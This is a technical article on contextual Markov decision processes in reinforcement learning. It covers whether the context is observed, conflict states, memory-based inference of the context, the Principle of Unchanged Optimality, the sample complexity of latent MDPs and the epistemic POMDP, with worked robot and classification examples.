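# Observed and unobserved context in contextual MDPs, and what it means for testing generalisation

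## What is a contextual MDP, and when is its context observed?

A contextual Markov decision process (CMDP) is a mathematical model of a family of environments in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions lead to reward. The environments share their states and actions but differ in a variable called the context, which might represent the friction of a floor, a destination or the number of a game level. Researchers use CMDPs mainly to study generalisation, which is whether a program trained in some of these environments also does well in others it was not trained in. How well it generalises can depend heavily on whether it has access to the context, and published definitions of the CMDP differ on whether it does.

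A robot delivers parcels inside office buildings. Its control program is the agent, and everything the program acts on is the environment, including the floor, the doors and the robot's own wheels. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as a camera image, and picks an action, such as a wheel speed. The environment then changes, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. Each delivery is an episode, which starts in the post room and ends at the recipient's door or when time runs out. The rewards of an episode add up to its return, though many algorithms give later rewards less weight, which favours faster deliveries. The aim is to find a policy with the highest possible expected return.

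How hard that is depends on what the agent can observe. Murphy's overview of the field, *Reinforcement Learning* (2025), starts from the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). In a POMDP the environment has a state, the next state depends only on the current state and the action, and the agent receives an observation that may show only part of the state. A Markov decision process (MDP) is the special case in which the agent observes the full state. Murphy gives the example of a maze, where an image of a door could come from many different places and the agent may need to act differently in each.

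### From one environment to a family

An MDP or a POMDP describes one environment, but the delivery robot faces many. The destination, the friction of the floor and the layout of the building change from one delivery to the next. Each of these is a context feature, and a context is one full set of values, such as room 214, a friction coefficient of 0.5 and the floor plan of the town hall. *Contextualize Me* (Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues, 2022) points out that a feature need not affect every part of the environment. A new destination changes which movements earn reward but not the physics, while a change in friction affects the physics but not which movements earn reward. A new layout changes almost everything, from where the robot can start to what its camera shows.

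A definition broad enough for all these cases comes from Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They define a CMDP as the tuple

$$\mathcal{M} = (S', A, O, R, T, C, \phi, p(s'|c), p(c)).$$

For the robot, the parts are these:

- $S'$ is the set of underlying states: the robot's position and speed, the charge in its battery, the people in the corridor.
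- $A$ is the set of actions and $O$ the set of observations.
- $C$ is the set of contexts, and $p(c)$ is the probability with which each one turns up.
- $p(s'|c)$ is the probability of each starting state, given the context.
- $R$ and $T$ are the reward function and the transition function. Both take the context as an input alongside the underlying state.
- $\phi: S' \times C \to O$ is the emission function, which turns an underlying state and a context into what the agent receives.

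The full state of the environment is the pair $(s', c)$. A CMDP is therefore a POMDP with the added restriction that the context cannot change within an episode. Formally, $T$ gives probability zero to every step from $(s, c)$ to $(s', c')$ where $c' \neq c$.

*Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015), which introduced the name, argues for treating static features as context rather than as part of the state. Including them in the state of one large MDP splits it into separate chains of states with no transitions between them. A single transition matrix would then contain blocks of zeros for the impossible transitions, and the model would be less compact and generalise less well than one with a smaller matrix for each context.

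In *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning*, Biedenkapp (2026) objects to the restriction because real contexts change during a task. For example, a robot might leave a paved path to let a pedestrian pass and end up on grass, where friction is different. The definition can cover this case if we treat friction as part of the underlying state, or if the context is a map of friction over the whole site, which stays the same while the robot drives across it. Slow drift, such as a joint that stiffens over months of poor maintenance, is not a problem as long as it is negligible within one delivery.

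Fixing the context to a single value $c^*$, so that $p(c^*) = 1$, leaves a single environment, which Kirk and colleagues call a context-MDP. For the robot, this is one building with one floor and one destination. Events in this environment can still be random. For example, a person may step out of a lift at a random moment, which a simulator generates from a random seed. Kirk and colleagues do not count this seed as context, because nobody controls this kind of randomness in the real world.

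### Training contexts, test contexts and the gap between them

To test generalisation, a researcher picks a training set $C_{\text{train}}$ and a test set $C_{\text{test}}$ of contexts from $C$. To restrict the CMDP to either set, the researcher drops all other contexts and rescales $p(c)$ so that the remaining probabilities add up to one. The robot might train in forty simulated buildings and be tested in ten new ones. The new buildings may come from the same distribution as the training buildings or from outside it, for example if every training floor was dry and the test includes an icy loading ramp.

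Kirk and colleagues call the resulting problem zero-shot policy transfer. The learning algorithm gets a limited amount of interaction with the training contexts and must produce a policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbf{R}(\pi, \mathcal{M}|_{C_{\text{test}}}),$$

where $\mathbf{R}$ is the expected return averaged over the contexts in the set. "Zero-shot" rules out any further training in the test contexts. It does not rule out adjustment within a single episode, because the definition allows the policy to use the history of the episode so far. A robot that brakes earlier after its first skid is still performing zero-shot. A robot that carries the lesson over to the next test delivery is not.

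A second measure often appears next to the test return. The generalisation gap is the average return in the training contexts minus the average return in the test contexts:

$$\mathrm{GenGap}(\pi) = \mathbf{R}(\pi, \mathcal{M}|_{C_{\text{train}}}) - \mathbf{R}(\pi, \mathcal{M}|_{C_{\text{test}}}).$$

A robot can have a small gap between training and test performance because it does badly in both. Suppose a completed delivery earns 1 and a failed one earns 0. A robot that turns its wheels at random might reach the right door in 2 deliveries out of 100. It has learned nothing about the training buildings, so we should expect it to do equally badly elsewhere, which makes its gap 0.02 − 0.02 = 0. A well-trained robot that succeeds in 90% of training deliveries and 70% of test deliveries has a gap of 0.20, so ranking the two by gap alone would put the random robot first.

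The random robot's gap is also zero only if the training and test buildings are equally hard. If the test buildings are smaller, random driving succeeds more often in them and the gap is negative. If they are larger, the gap is positive even without overfitting. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend test performance as the main measure. They recommend the gap as a supplement for separating algorithms with nearly equal test returns, or for users who care more about avoiding unpleasant surprises at deployment than about the highest average.

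### When the context counts as observed

Nothing so far settles what the robot receives. In the tuple, that is the job of $\phi$, and Kirk and colleagues give an exact test. The context is observed if the observation splits into an ordinary part and the context itself, that is, if $O = O' \times C$ and

$$\phi((s', c)) = (\phi'(s'), c)$$

for some function $\phi'$ that yields the ordinary part. Otherwise the context is unobserved. A robot passes the test if every camera image arrives together with the destination, the friction coefficient and the floor plan.

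The test treats the context as a whole, so a robot that receives its destination but not the friction coefficient fails it. For practical cases it makes more sense to consider each feature separately, as Kirk and colleagues do informally for self-driving cars. The car must be told its destination to know which journey to make, but it may have to infer other parts of the context from what it observes.

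The test also concerns only the agent. An engineer who sets the friction in a simulator to 0.3 controls the context, but the context is unobserved if the robot isn't given that number. A policy also doesn't have to use a context that is observed. Biedenkapp distinguishes a context-oblivious policy, which takes only the state as input, from a context-aware one, which takes the state and the context (the more common term is context-conditioned). Whether the context is observed can also differ between training and deployment. The friction coefficient is available in a simulator but isn't given for a real floor. For that reason, Kirk and colleagues doubt that a policy conditioned on the context will be useful when a robot moves from simulation to reality.

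A CMDP can be an MDP only if the agent observes the context, because an agent in an MDP observes the full state, which here is $(s', c)$. Observing the context is not sufficient, because the agent must also observe $s'$. A robot that observes its destination, the friction and a complete floor plan may still be unable to see the trolley around the next corner, or to tell which of several identical corridors it is in. In that case $\phi'$ hides some of the underlying state, and the CMDP is still a POMDP even though its context is fully observed.

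The formal test has only two outcomes, but the robot example shows why a third category is useful. If the dispatcher sends "room 214" as a separate input, the destination is explicitly given. If the dispatcher sends no message but the parcel has a printed label in full view of the camera, the test classifies the context as unobserved, because the observation is just an image with no slot for the context. Yet the image determines the destination, so the context is implicitly observable, a possibility that Biedenkapp concedes in a footnote on policies without explicit access. If the label is also covered, two deliveries to different rooms can begin with the same image, and the destination is inaccessible. *When to ASK* (2026), which uses the CMDP to study when a reinforcement-learning agent should ask a language model for help, expresses this last case as $\phi(s, c) = \phi(s', c')$ for two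 different contexts, so that the policy cannot always tell which one it is in.

A context is in the middle category, implicitly observable, if some function $g$ recovers it from any single observation, so that $g(\phi(s', c)) = c$ for every underlying state $s'$. Such an observation contains as much information as one with $c$ attached. The requirement that an MDP's context be observed is therefore best read as a requirement that the input contain this information, in whatever format. If the camera image determined both the underlying state and the context, the robot would be in an MDP even if it never received the context as a list.

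Whether a feature is visible depends on both the feature and the agent's sensors, so the destination can fall into any of the three categories. Friction usually can't be determined from a single image, since dry and freshly polished stone can look alike, but a policy with memory may be able to infer it from how the wheels slip over several steps. The layout's visibility can change during a single delivery, because the agent can read a floor plan on the wall by the lift but can no longer see it fifty metres down the corridor. A context can also be given explicitly without being informative. The random seed of a generated level identifies the level but, as Benjamins and colleagues note, "provides no semantic information" about it.

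### One name, several assumptions

The name "contextual MDP" does not show which of these cases applies, so readers should check each paper. Murphy defines the context as a "hidden static parameter" on which the dynamics and rewards depend. Murphy's example is a video game with procedurally generated levels, where "hidden" is ambiguous because the agent may not receive the level's number but can usually see a good part of the level on the screen.

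Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar (2025), in *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts*, assume instead that the context is "fully observable and fixed over an episode", and their policies take it as an input. Their method requires this because they train in a single context and use a linear approximation to estimate what would happen in neighbouring ones, which depends on the distance between the two contexts. They also let the agent observe how rewards and transitions would respond to a small change in the context, which is much more information than a friction reading.

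In the same year, *Observations Meet Actions* (2025) defined contextual reinforcement learning around an *unobserved* variable, sampled once at the start of each episode, which the agent has to infer from interaction. Under the first paper's definition, a delivery robot would read the friction from an input, whereas under this one it would have to infer the friction from how it skids. Papers that cite the same earlier work can also differ on whether the context is observed. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) follows both Hallak and colleagues and Kirk and colleagues, but makes the context latent. The definition of Kirk and colleagues allows this because it deliberately leaves open whether the context is observed, so that one tuple covers both settings.

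The disagreement over whether context is observed predates the term "contextual MDP". *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (Doshi-Velez and Konidaris, 2013) describes an agent that swings bats of different lengths or handles cups with different amounts of liquid. In its model, a vector of parameters is set at the start of each task and stays fixed until the next. The parameters affect only the dynamics, so the reward function is the same for every task. The agent never sees the parameters, but it knows when a new task begins. Each task is an ordinary MDP once its parameters are set, and the collection of tasks is a POMDP whose hidden part stays constant during each task. In the delivery example, this corresponds to hidden friction and a destination that never changes.

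Two years later, Hallak and colleagues allowed for both observed and hidden contexts in one paper. Their abstract calls the context hidden, but their formal definition maps each context to an MDP without specifying what the agent sees. They then describe an observable context as the simplest scenario, in which the problem reduces to generalising correctly from the context to the model, but they go on to treat only latent contexts. Their main application explains this choice, because a website doesn't know a new visitor's age or gender and must infer the type of visitor from the pages visited. Murphy's definition follows their treatment of latent contexts.

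Modi, Jiang and colleagues (2017), in *Markov Decision Processes with Continuous Side Information*, kept almost the same tuple but assumed that contexts are "fully observed and available before the interaction starts". They warn in a footnote that Hallak and colleagues assumed otherwise. The assumption again suits the application, in which an agent treats patients who arrive with laboratory results and a medical history. In each round the agent observes the context, chooses a policy and then runs an episode. Methods for hidden contexts first have to explore to identify the context, and Modi and colleagues argue that a course of treatment may be too short for that.

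In this setting, the agent sees the context but does not know its effect. It sees a patient's laboratory results, for example, but has to learn from earlier patients how someone with those results will respond to a drug, on the assumption that similar patients respond similarly. Likewise, a robot that reads a friction coefficient of 0.5 cannot use the number until training has linked it to a braking distance.

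Kirk and colleagues adapted their definition from *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021), which splits the state of an MDP into a context that stays constant through the episode and a sub-state that varies. The agent in an MDP observes the state, so it observes the context too. In *Block Contextual MDPs for Continual Learning* (2021), the context is hidden and also determines the observation space. Kirk and colleagues placed an emission function $\phi$ between the state and the agent, so their definition doesn't fix whether the agent observes the context, and each study has to choose and report this.

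## How does hiding the context change the best an agent can do?

Hiding the context can lower the highest return any policy can reach. The loss is zero in some CMDPs and nearly the whole return in others. It depends on whether different contexts require different actions in situations that look the same to the agent, and on how much return the agent must give up to identify the context.

### Conflict states

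Benjamins and colleagues set a strict standard for success. They count a policy as optimal for a CMDP only if it earns the highest possible expected return in every context, so doing best on average is not enough. If $G_{c,\pi}$ is the return of policy $\pi$ in context $c$, an optimal policy $\pi^*$ satisfies

$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[G_{c,\pi}] \quad \text{for every context } c.$$

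When the context is hidden, a single policy that is optimal in every context may not exist. One example is a CMDP with three states. In the original context, action $a_0$ leads to state $S_1$, which gives a reward of 10. A second context changes the transitions, so that $a_0$ leads to $S_2$ and a reward of only 1, while $S_1$ still gives 10. A third changes the rewards instead, so that $a_0$ still leads to $S_1$, but $S_1$ now gives 1. An agent that has learned to choose $a_0$ in the original context will choose wrongly in the other two, because the starting state doesn't show which context it is in.

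Benjamins and colleagues call a state where the best action depends on the context a conflict state. For the delivery robot, this might be when it approaches a corner at full speed, where it should keep going on dry stone but brake on wet stone. If the observation is the same in both cases, a memoryless policy has to act the same way in both.

They then argue that, for any two contexts, either one policy is optimal in both or there is at least one conflict state. The argument tries to build the common policy state by state, starting from a policy that is optimal in context 1. Some states are reachable only in context 2. The starting policy has no action there, so we can fill in the best action for context 2 without losing anything in context 1. Other states are reachable in both contexts, and if the action from context 1 is also best in context 2, we keep it. The construction fails only at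 a state that is reachable in both contexts and where the two disagree. (If several actions tie for best, the contexts disagree only when no action is best in both.)

Their main theorem is that a policy optimal in every context is certain to exist only among policies that take the context as an input. If no policy that receives only the state is optimal in both contexts, a conflict state exists. A state-only policy takes the same action there in both contexts, and that action is wrong in at least one of them. A context-conditioned policy $\pi(s, c)$ avoids this by following the best policy for whichever context it receives.

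Not every CMDP requires the context. If buildings differ only in the colour of their carpets, the best action is the same in all of them, and a context-oblivious policy can do as well as one that sees the context. A conflict state is also harmless if the agent never needs to go there. Dry and icy weather may require different speeds on the loading ramp, but if the quickest route avoids the ramp in any weather, one policy is optimal in both. An implicitly observable context produces no conflict either, because parcels with different labels give the robot different observations. Benjamins and colleagues assume that agents usually generalise this way, but they don't consider it reliable.

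The theorem also leaves open how much return an agent loses when the context is hidden. To measure this, Benjamins and colleagues define the optimality gap as the best possible return in each context minus the policy's return, averaged over contexts. They point out that one can construct CMDPs in which a context-oblivious policy performs arbitrarily badly.

When there are few contexts, hiding them can reduce the best achievable return only by a limited amount. Kwon, Efroni and colleagues (2021) note in *RL for Latent MDPs* that, in CMDPs with $M$ hidden contexts and rewards of 0 or 1, the best memoryless policy earns at least $1/M$ of what the best policy with memory earns. The same fraction holds against a context-conditioned policy, because at least one of the $M$ contexts must contribute $1/M$ or more of that policy's expected return, and a memoryless policy can collect this share by always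 acting as if that context applied. With two contexts the loss is at most half, but with a thousand contexts the memoryless policy is guaranteed only a thousandth of the return. If rewards can be negative there is no such guarantee, because acting for the wrong context may lose more than acting for the right one earns.

### What memory can recover

The proof of the theorem relies on the policy taking the same action whenever the agent is in the same state. A memoryless policy does this, but a policy with memory can act differently in the same state if the episode so far has been different.

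Suppose the robot's route starts with a straight corridor, where gentle acceleration is best on any floor. By the time the robot reaches the corner, its wheels have either slipped or gripped. A policy with memory can use this to decide whether to brake, so it does as well as a policy that is given the friction coefficient. If the route starts at the corner, there is no history to use, and the policy with memory has to guess.

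An example from Biedenkapp lets us calculate how much reward an agent loses by guessing. The context $c$ and the action $a$ are each 0 or 1, and the reward is $r = a \oplus c$ (exclusive or, XOR), so the agent earns 1 if its action differs from the context and 0 if they match. Biedenkapp concludes that an agent without the context cannot work out which action is best. That is right for a memoryless policy, or for any policy that acts only once. It need not hold for an agent that sees and remembers its rewards over a longer episode, such as one of ten steps in which the context stays fixed and both values are equally likely.

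An agent that observes the context chooses correctly every time and earns 10. A memoryless policy that doesn't observe it must choose action 1 with a fixed probability $p$. It earns $p$ per step on average if the context is 0 and $1-p$ if the context is 1. These average to one half for any $p$, so its expected return is 5.

A policy with memory also has to guess at the first step, and earns 0.5 there on average. It can then infer the context from the reward, repeating its action if the reward was 1 and switching if it was 0. It earns 1 at each of the remaining nine steps, for an expected return of 9.5. No policy can do better without observing the context, because nothing distinguishes the two contexts before the first choice.

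The missing half point is the price of finding out. The agent pays it once per episode, so it matters less in longer episodes. With a thousand steps it is 0.05% of the achievable return, and with a single step it is half. The price also depends on what a wrong guess leads to and on what the agent can observe afterwards, as some variations on the example show:

| Expected return | Ten steps | One step | Ten steps, but a wrong choice ends the episode | Ten steps, but the agent doesn't see its rewards |
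|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context observed | 10 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Context hidden, policy with memory | 9.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Context hidden, memoryless policy | 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 5 |

If a wrong choice ends the episode, memory is useless, because the agent only gets to choose again if its first guess was right. A robot that discovers the ice by sliding off the ramp has no chance to use what it learned. Memory is also useless if the agent doesn't see its rewards, since they are the only evidence about the context in this example.

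In most problems the evidence is less clear-cut, and the agent becomes gradually more confident about its context. Its belief $b_t(m)$ is the probability of context $m$ given everything that has happened in the episode up to step $t$. Kwon and colleagues give the update, which is Bayes' rule:

$$b_{t+1}(m) \propto b_t(m) \cdot P_m(\text{latest reward and next state}).$$

Here $P_m$ is the probability of those events in context $m$, given the current state and the action, and $\propto$ means that we rescale the results to add up to one. The belief shifts toward the contexts in which the latest events were more likely. In the XOR example, the belief starts at one half for each context. Choosing 0 always yields 1 in context 1 and never does in context 0, so if the agent chooses 0 and receives 1, its belief in context 1 rises to one.

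The belief contains everything in the history that is relevant to the context. *MATE* (2026), which proposes a form of memory for agents in CMDPs, uses this to write the optimal policy as a function of the current state and the belief. Treating the two together as one state turns the CMDP into an ordinary MDP with a much larger state space. Its optimal policy accounts for both an action's reward and its effect on the belief. For example, a robot might brake briefly in the first corridor to test the floor, which is worthwhile if the test takes one second and removes a 50% chance of a mistake that would lose ten seconds.

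### The Principle of Unchanged Optimality

If no policy can do well in every context, a low test score may reflect the test rather than the agent. To prevent this, Irpan and Song (2019) propose in *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization* that a benchmark for generalisation should allow a single policy that is optimal in all of its training, validation and test environments.

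The idea comes from image classification, where researchers often create extra training data by reflecting pictures or changing their brightness. A brighter picture of a dog is still a picture of a dog, and no picture has both "dog" and "cat" as its correct label. One function could therefore classify every picture correctly, and the only difficulty is finding it. In reinforcement learning, a hidden change to the environment can have the same effect as giving one picture two labels.

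Some benchmarks satisfy the principle. CoinRun, a platform game with generated levels, varies the on-screen textures, which don't affect the best action. The principle also holds if a simulator's random seed determines only the starting state, because a policy that is optimal in the original environment is optimal from each starting state.

Irpan and Song's main example of a violation comes from MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which agents learn to move jointed bodies. In many of its tasks, the agent observes only the position and velocity of each joint. If a researcher varies gravity, acceleration changes, but the agent can't read acceleration from the velocity at a single moment. The observation may be identical under high and low gravity while the best action differs, so no memoryless policy is optimal in both.

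When the context is hidden, some policy still has the highest average return over all contexts, and Irpan and Song accept that this may be good enough for someone who wants a robust policy. But they argue that the benchmark becomes more like a test of memorisation, because the best policy for a handful of training contexts is a compromise between those contexts and may be a poor one for the whole family. Hiding the context also makes scores hard to interpret. In the ten-step XOR example, a memoryless agent that earns 5 out of 10 is doing as well as any memoryless agent can, even though its score looks like a failure.

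They suggest two ways to deal with the hidden parameter: append it to the observation, which they call conceptual but impractical, or give the policy the history of the episode so that it can infer the parameter. Both follow from an informal rule that a policy should have all the information it needs to predict the optimal action. Following this rule guarantees only that some policy is optimal in both the training contexts and the others. A policy that is optimal in the training contexts can still fail in the others.

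The rule doesn't account for when the information arrives, which matters if the agent has to give up reward to infer the context. In the XOR example, a policy with memory that starts with action 1 earns 10 in context 0 and 9 in context 1. If it starts with action 0, it earns 9 in context 0 and 10 in context 1. Each context has a policy that earns 10, but no policy without access to the context earns 10 in both. Read literally, the principle is therefore violated even though the agent has a perfect memory. Access to the history fully solves the problem only if the agent can identify the context without losing reward, and can do so before it reaches the first conflict state. The history also has to contain information about the context. Irpan and Song write it as a sequence of past states and actions, without rewards, and in the XOR example such a history contains no such information.

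If we relaxed the principle to require only a policy that is optimal given what the agent can know, every benchmark with a best average policy would pass, including the MuJoCo tasks with hidden gravity, and the principle would no longer rule anything out. This relaxed standard may still be the right one for judging an agent. *Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which studies learning from a fixed dataset, cites a 2023 result that for some families of contextual MDPs it is impossible to determine an optimal policy for each individual MDP. It therefore aims for a single state-dependent policy that generalises well across all of them.

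It seems more useful to report how large the violation is, measured as the difference between the best return with the context and the best return with memory alone. If the difference is tiny, as it may be for a walking robot that can sense gravity within a few of its thousand steps, the benchmark satisfies the principle for practical purposes. If it is large, researchers should compare an agent with the best policy that has memory, not with one that is given the context. By that comparison, an agent that averages 9.5 in the XOR example has not failed to generalise.

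### Learning a policy when the context is hidden

Even when a good policy with memory exists, it can be hard to find, partly for computational reasons. Kwon and colleagues cite a proof that computing the exact optimal policy for a hidden context is PSPACE-hard, even for someone who knows the transitions and rewards of every context. No efficient general method is known, and most computer scientists don't expect one. Finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard, so giving up memory doesn't make the problem easy. Approximate methods are feasible when the number of contexts is small.

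An agent that doesn't know the transitions and rewards also has to learn them from experience. Kwon and colleagues prove that this can take a number of episodes that is exponential in the number of contexts. For $S$ states, $A$ actions and $M$ contexts that stay hidden even after the episode, they construct a case in which any algorithm needs at least on the order of

$$\left(\frac{SA}{M}\right)^{M} \cdot \frac{1}{\epsilon^2}$$

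episodes to find a policy whose expected return is within $\epsilon$ of the best. The case resembles a combination lock. One sequence of $M$ actions earns a reward of 1 in one of the contexts, and every other sequence earns nothing and gives no information. If we ignore constants and the factor for accuracy, 20 states and 5 actions give 2,500 episodes for two contexts, 3.2 million for five and 10 billion for ten. This is a worst case, and other CMDPs with the same number of contexts may be much easier.

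The bound no longer applies if the algorithm learns the context at the end of each episode. The policy still has to act without knowing the context, so the best achievable return doesn't change. But the algorithm can now sort its experience by context and estimate each environment separately. For this case, Kwon and colleagues give an algorithm whose total shortfall after $N$ actions, in episodes of $H$ steps, is at most on the order of $HS\sqrt{MAN}$. They measure the shortfall against the best policy that the available planning method could find with full knowledge of the environments. The average shortfall per episode therefore shrinks towards zero, at a rate that is polynomial in all the quantities.

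They also ran the algorithm on small random problems with seven contexts. It converged to the optimal policy when it received the true context after each episode. When it had to infer the contexts starting from a poor initial model, it could get stuck with a worse policy. A simulator always records the context, so researchers can hide it from the policy and still give it to the training algorithm, and their results will depend on whether they do.

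Without such labels, learning is easier if the contexts behave differently enough for the agent to tell them apart. Chen, Daskalakis and colleagues (2024), in *Near-Optimal Learning and Planning in Separated Latent MDPs*, give the example of a robot that moves around a city and can't sense the weather, which affects the pavement. They assume that for every state and action, the probabilities of the next state differ between any two contexts by at least $\delta$. (The measure is total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap.) Learning from a polynomial number of samples then requires episodes of at least roughly

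$$H_\star \approx \frac{\log(L/\varepsilon)}{\delta^2}$$

steps, where $L$ is the number of contexts and $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error. They also give an algorithm that succeeds with episodes only slightly longer than this. The threshold is about the time it takes to identify the context from the history with an error probability of at most $\varepsilon$. With ten contexts and a permitted error of 1%, and ignoring constants, it is about 28 steps for $\delta = 0.5$ and about 690 for $\delta = 0.1$.

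Their assumption is strong because it requires the contexts to differ everywhere. Icy and dry pavements might meet it for a robot that is always moving, but deliveries to two neighbouring rooms wouldn't, since nothing differs until the robot reaches the doors. Chen and colleagues have a separate result for contexts that look alike at first but that any $N$ steps of history identify with certainty. Efficient learning is then possible if episodes last at least $2N$ steps, and they prove that this threshold is sharp.

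Kwon, Mannor and colleagues (2024), in *RL in Latent MDPs is Tractable*, removed the assumption that contexts differ. Their algorithm keeps a set of candidate models that fit the data so far. It looks for a memoryless policy for which two candidates make different predictions, collects new data by running combinations of such policies, and discards the candidates that no longer fit. Once the remaining candidates make matching predictions for all memoryless policies, their predictions also nearly match for all policies with memory, so the algorithm can pick any candidate and compute its optimal policy, which may need memory.

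The guarantee holds for a fixed number of contexts $M$ and episodes longer than $2M$ steps, and it matches the exponential lower bound from 2021 up to polynomial factors. It describes how the difficulty scales, but the number of episodes in the guarantee is far from practical. Even with only two contexts, that number grows with at least the eighteenth power of the number of states.

### A shared policy can also be hard to find

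Hidden context causes only part of the difficulty. In *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?*, Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021) prove a lower bound for a learner with far more access than a robot would have. It can sample environments at will and try any action in any state of those environments. The environments share the same deterministic transitions, and their rewards differ only slightly, by on the order of $1/H$ per step. Each environment is easy to solve separately. One policy is optimal from the starting state in all of them, so the family satisfies the Principle of Unchanged Optimality.

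Even so, finding a policy with a near-optimal average return can take on the order of $\min(A^H, 2^d)$ queries, where $d$ is the number of features that describe a state and action. "Near-optimal" here means within 1/4 of the best linear policy's average return, with returns between 0 and 1. The family is a tree of possible action sequences, and the small differences in reward are enough to hide the one sequence that works everywhere.

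Conflict states help to explain why this is possible. The shared policy is optimal when followed from the start of an episode, but the environments may still demand different actions in states that it never visits. A learner that strays into such a state finds a good way to continue in each environment, but does not detect that no single way is good in all of them. Malik and colleagues show that the problem becomes tractable under a stronger condition, Strong Proximity, which requires one policy to be nearly optimal from every state in every environment. This rules out serious conflicts.

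Malik and colleagues' algorithm then builds the policy one step at a time. At each step it tries every action in a sample of environments, estimates how much return is still achievable afterwards, and keeps the action with the highest average. Because one policy is nearly optimal in every environment, it can achieve almost all of the estimated average return. The proof also requires all environments to share the same deterministic transitions, so it doesn't cover environments whose floors differ in friction. They describe the result as preliminary and the setting as a toy one.

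## Can a context in plain view still be unknown to the agent?

An agent can see everything relevant about a new context and still not know what to do in it. Conflict states arise only when different contexts look the same, so if the observation always determines the context, one policy can be optimal in all of them. But an agent trained in only a few contexts may be unable to tell which policy that is. Ghosh and colleagues show that such an agent faces much the same problem as one whose context is hidden.

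One example is a robot zookeeper that has to find the otter enclosure in each new zoo. It can peek through the windows of all the habitats, which works 95% of the time in every zoo. It can also follow a hand-drawn map that unambiguously identifies the enclosure, which works whenever the robot reads the map correctly. The zoo is the context, and the map makes the relevant part of it implicitly observable.

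In the training zoos, the robot can learn to interpret every map perfectly. Following the map then gives a higher return than peeking, so an algorithm that maximises training return will learn to follow the map. But if the robot interprets only 90% of new maps correctly, it would do better to peek in a new zoo, even though peeking was worse in every training zoo.

More training can solve this problem. A robot that trains in enough zoos will interpret more than 95% of new maps correctly, and following the map will then be the better strategy everywhere. But when friction is hidden because wet and dry stone look the same to a delivery robot's camera, more training won't make it visible.

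### The epistemic POMDP

Ghosh and colleagues formalise the zookeeper's problem as an epistemic POMDP ("epistemic" means relating to knowledge). Let $\mathcal{M}$ stand for an entire CMDP, including what happens in contexts the agent has never entered. The construction has four steps:

1. A prior $P(\mathcal{M})$ gives the probability of each possible CMDP before training.
2. Training supplies evidence $D$, which consists of the transitions and rewards in the training contexts. Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior $P(\mathcal{M}|D)$. The CMDPs that remain likely fit the training contexts but may disagree about new ones.
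3. Each episode of the epistemic POMDP starts with a random draw of one $\mathcal{M}$ from the posterior, followed by a starting state from that $\mathcal{M}$.
4. The chosen $\mathcal{M}$ determines all transitions and rewards until the episode ends. The agent observes the state $s$ but not $\mathcal{M}$.

The full state is the pair $(\mathcal{M}, s)$, where $\mathcal{M}$ is hidden and constant, just like a hidden context. For the zookeeper, each $\mathcal{M}$ contains a different rule for interpreting maps. The robot sees the map of its zoo but not which rule is correct.

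The construction is useful because a policy's return in the epistemic POMDP equals its expected test return given the evidence:

$$J_{\text{epistemic}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M} \sim P(\mathcal{M}|D)}\left[J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi)\right].$$

Here $J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi)$ is the return of $\pi$ averaged over all contexts in $\mathcal{M}$. The optimal policy in the epistemic POMDP, called Bayes-optimal, therefore has the highest expected test return.

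This equality holds only if the prior is well specified, meaning that the true CMDP is itself a draw from $P(\mathcal{M})$. In practice, nobody can check this for a set of video games or buildings. If the prior is wrong, a policy can do well in the epistemic POMDP but badly in the test.

### Guessing until the answer is right

In a second example, the agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing from the FashionMNIST dataset and has to name it. A correct guess ends the episode. A wrong guess gives a reward of -1, and the agent must guess again for the same picture. The picture is the context and fully determines the label, so the optimal policy gives the right label on the first guess.

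Ghosh and colleagues trained an agent on 10,000 pictures with DQN, a standard algorithm that learns the value of each action. The policy always gives the same picture the same label, so if its first guess for a new picture is wrong, it repeats that guess until it reaches the 20-step limit. Ghosh and colleagues compared it with an agent that guesses at random after its first mistake and one that works by elimination, trying the labels from most to least likely. All three did equally well on the training pictures, but the DQN policy did worst on the test pictures.

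Suppose there are only two labels and, given everything the agent has learned, a new picture shows a shirt with probability 0.64 and a coat with probability 0.36. An agent that always guesses "shirt" is never right when the picture shows a coat. With the 20-step limit, it makes 0.36 × 20 = 7.2 wrong guesses on average, and without a limit the average is infinite. An agent that guesses "shirt" and then, if that is wrong, "coat" makes only 0.36 wrong guesses on average.

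Elimination requires memory. A memoryless agent can only choose a probability $q$ of guessing "shirt" at each step. If it guesses the true label with probability $x$, it makes $1/x - 1$ wrong guesses on average, so its expected cost is

$$\frac{0.64}{q} + \frac{0.36}{1-q} - 1.$$

Ghosh and colleagues show that the best memoryless policy guesses each label in proportion to the square root of its probability. The square roots here are 0.8 and 0.6, so the agent should guess "shirt" with probability 4/7 and "coat" with probability 3/7. It then makes 1.12 + 0.84 − 1 = 0.96 wrong guesses on average. Tossing a fair coin gives an average of 1, as does guessing in proportion to the probabilities themselves.

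In ordinary image classification, there is only one guess per picture, so always choosing the more likely label is best. The uncertainty matters more here because the agent can try again and learn from its failures. A wrong prior can lead the agent to make more wrong guesses than it expects. If 64% of such pictures are really coats, elimination leads to 0.64 wrong guesses on average, instead of the 0.36 implied by the agent's beliefs.

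Two further constructions rule out simple fixes. In the first, a policy that is optimal in nearly every CMDP the evidence allows still does badly on average. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the agent is in a CMDP where an action earns 1 per step, and a 1% chance that it is in one where the action loses 199 per step. Doing nothing earns 0 in both. Always taking the action is optimal in 99% of cases, yet it loses 1 per step on average. An agent that chooses between acting and doing nothing with equal probability loses half as much.

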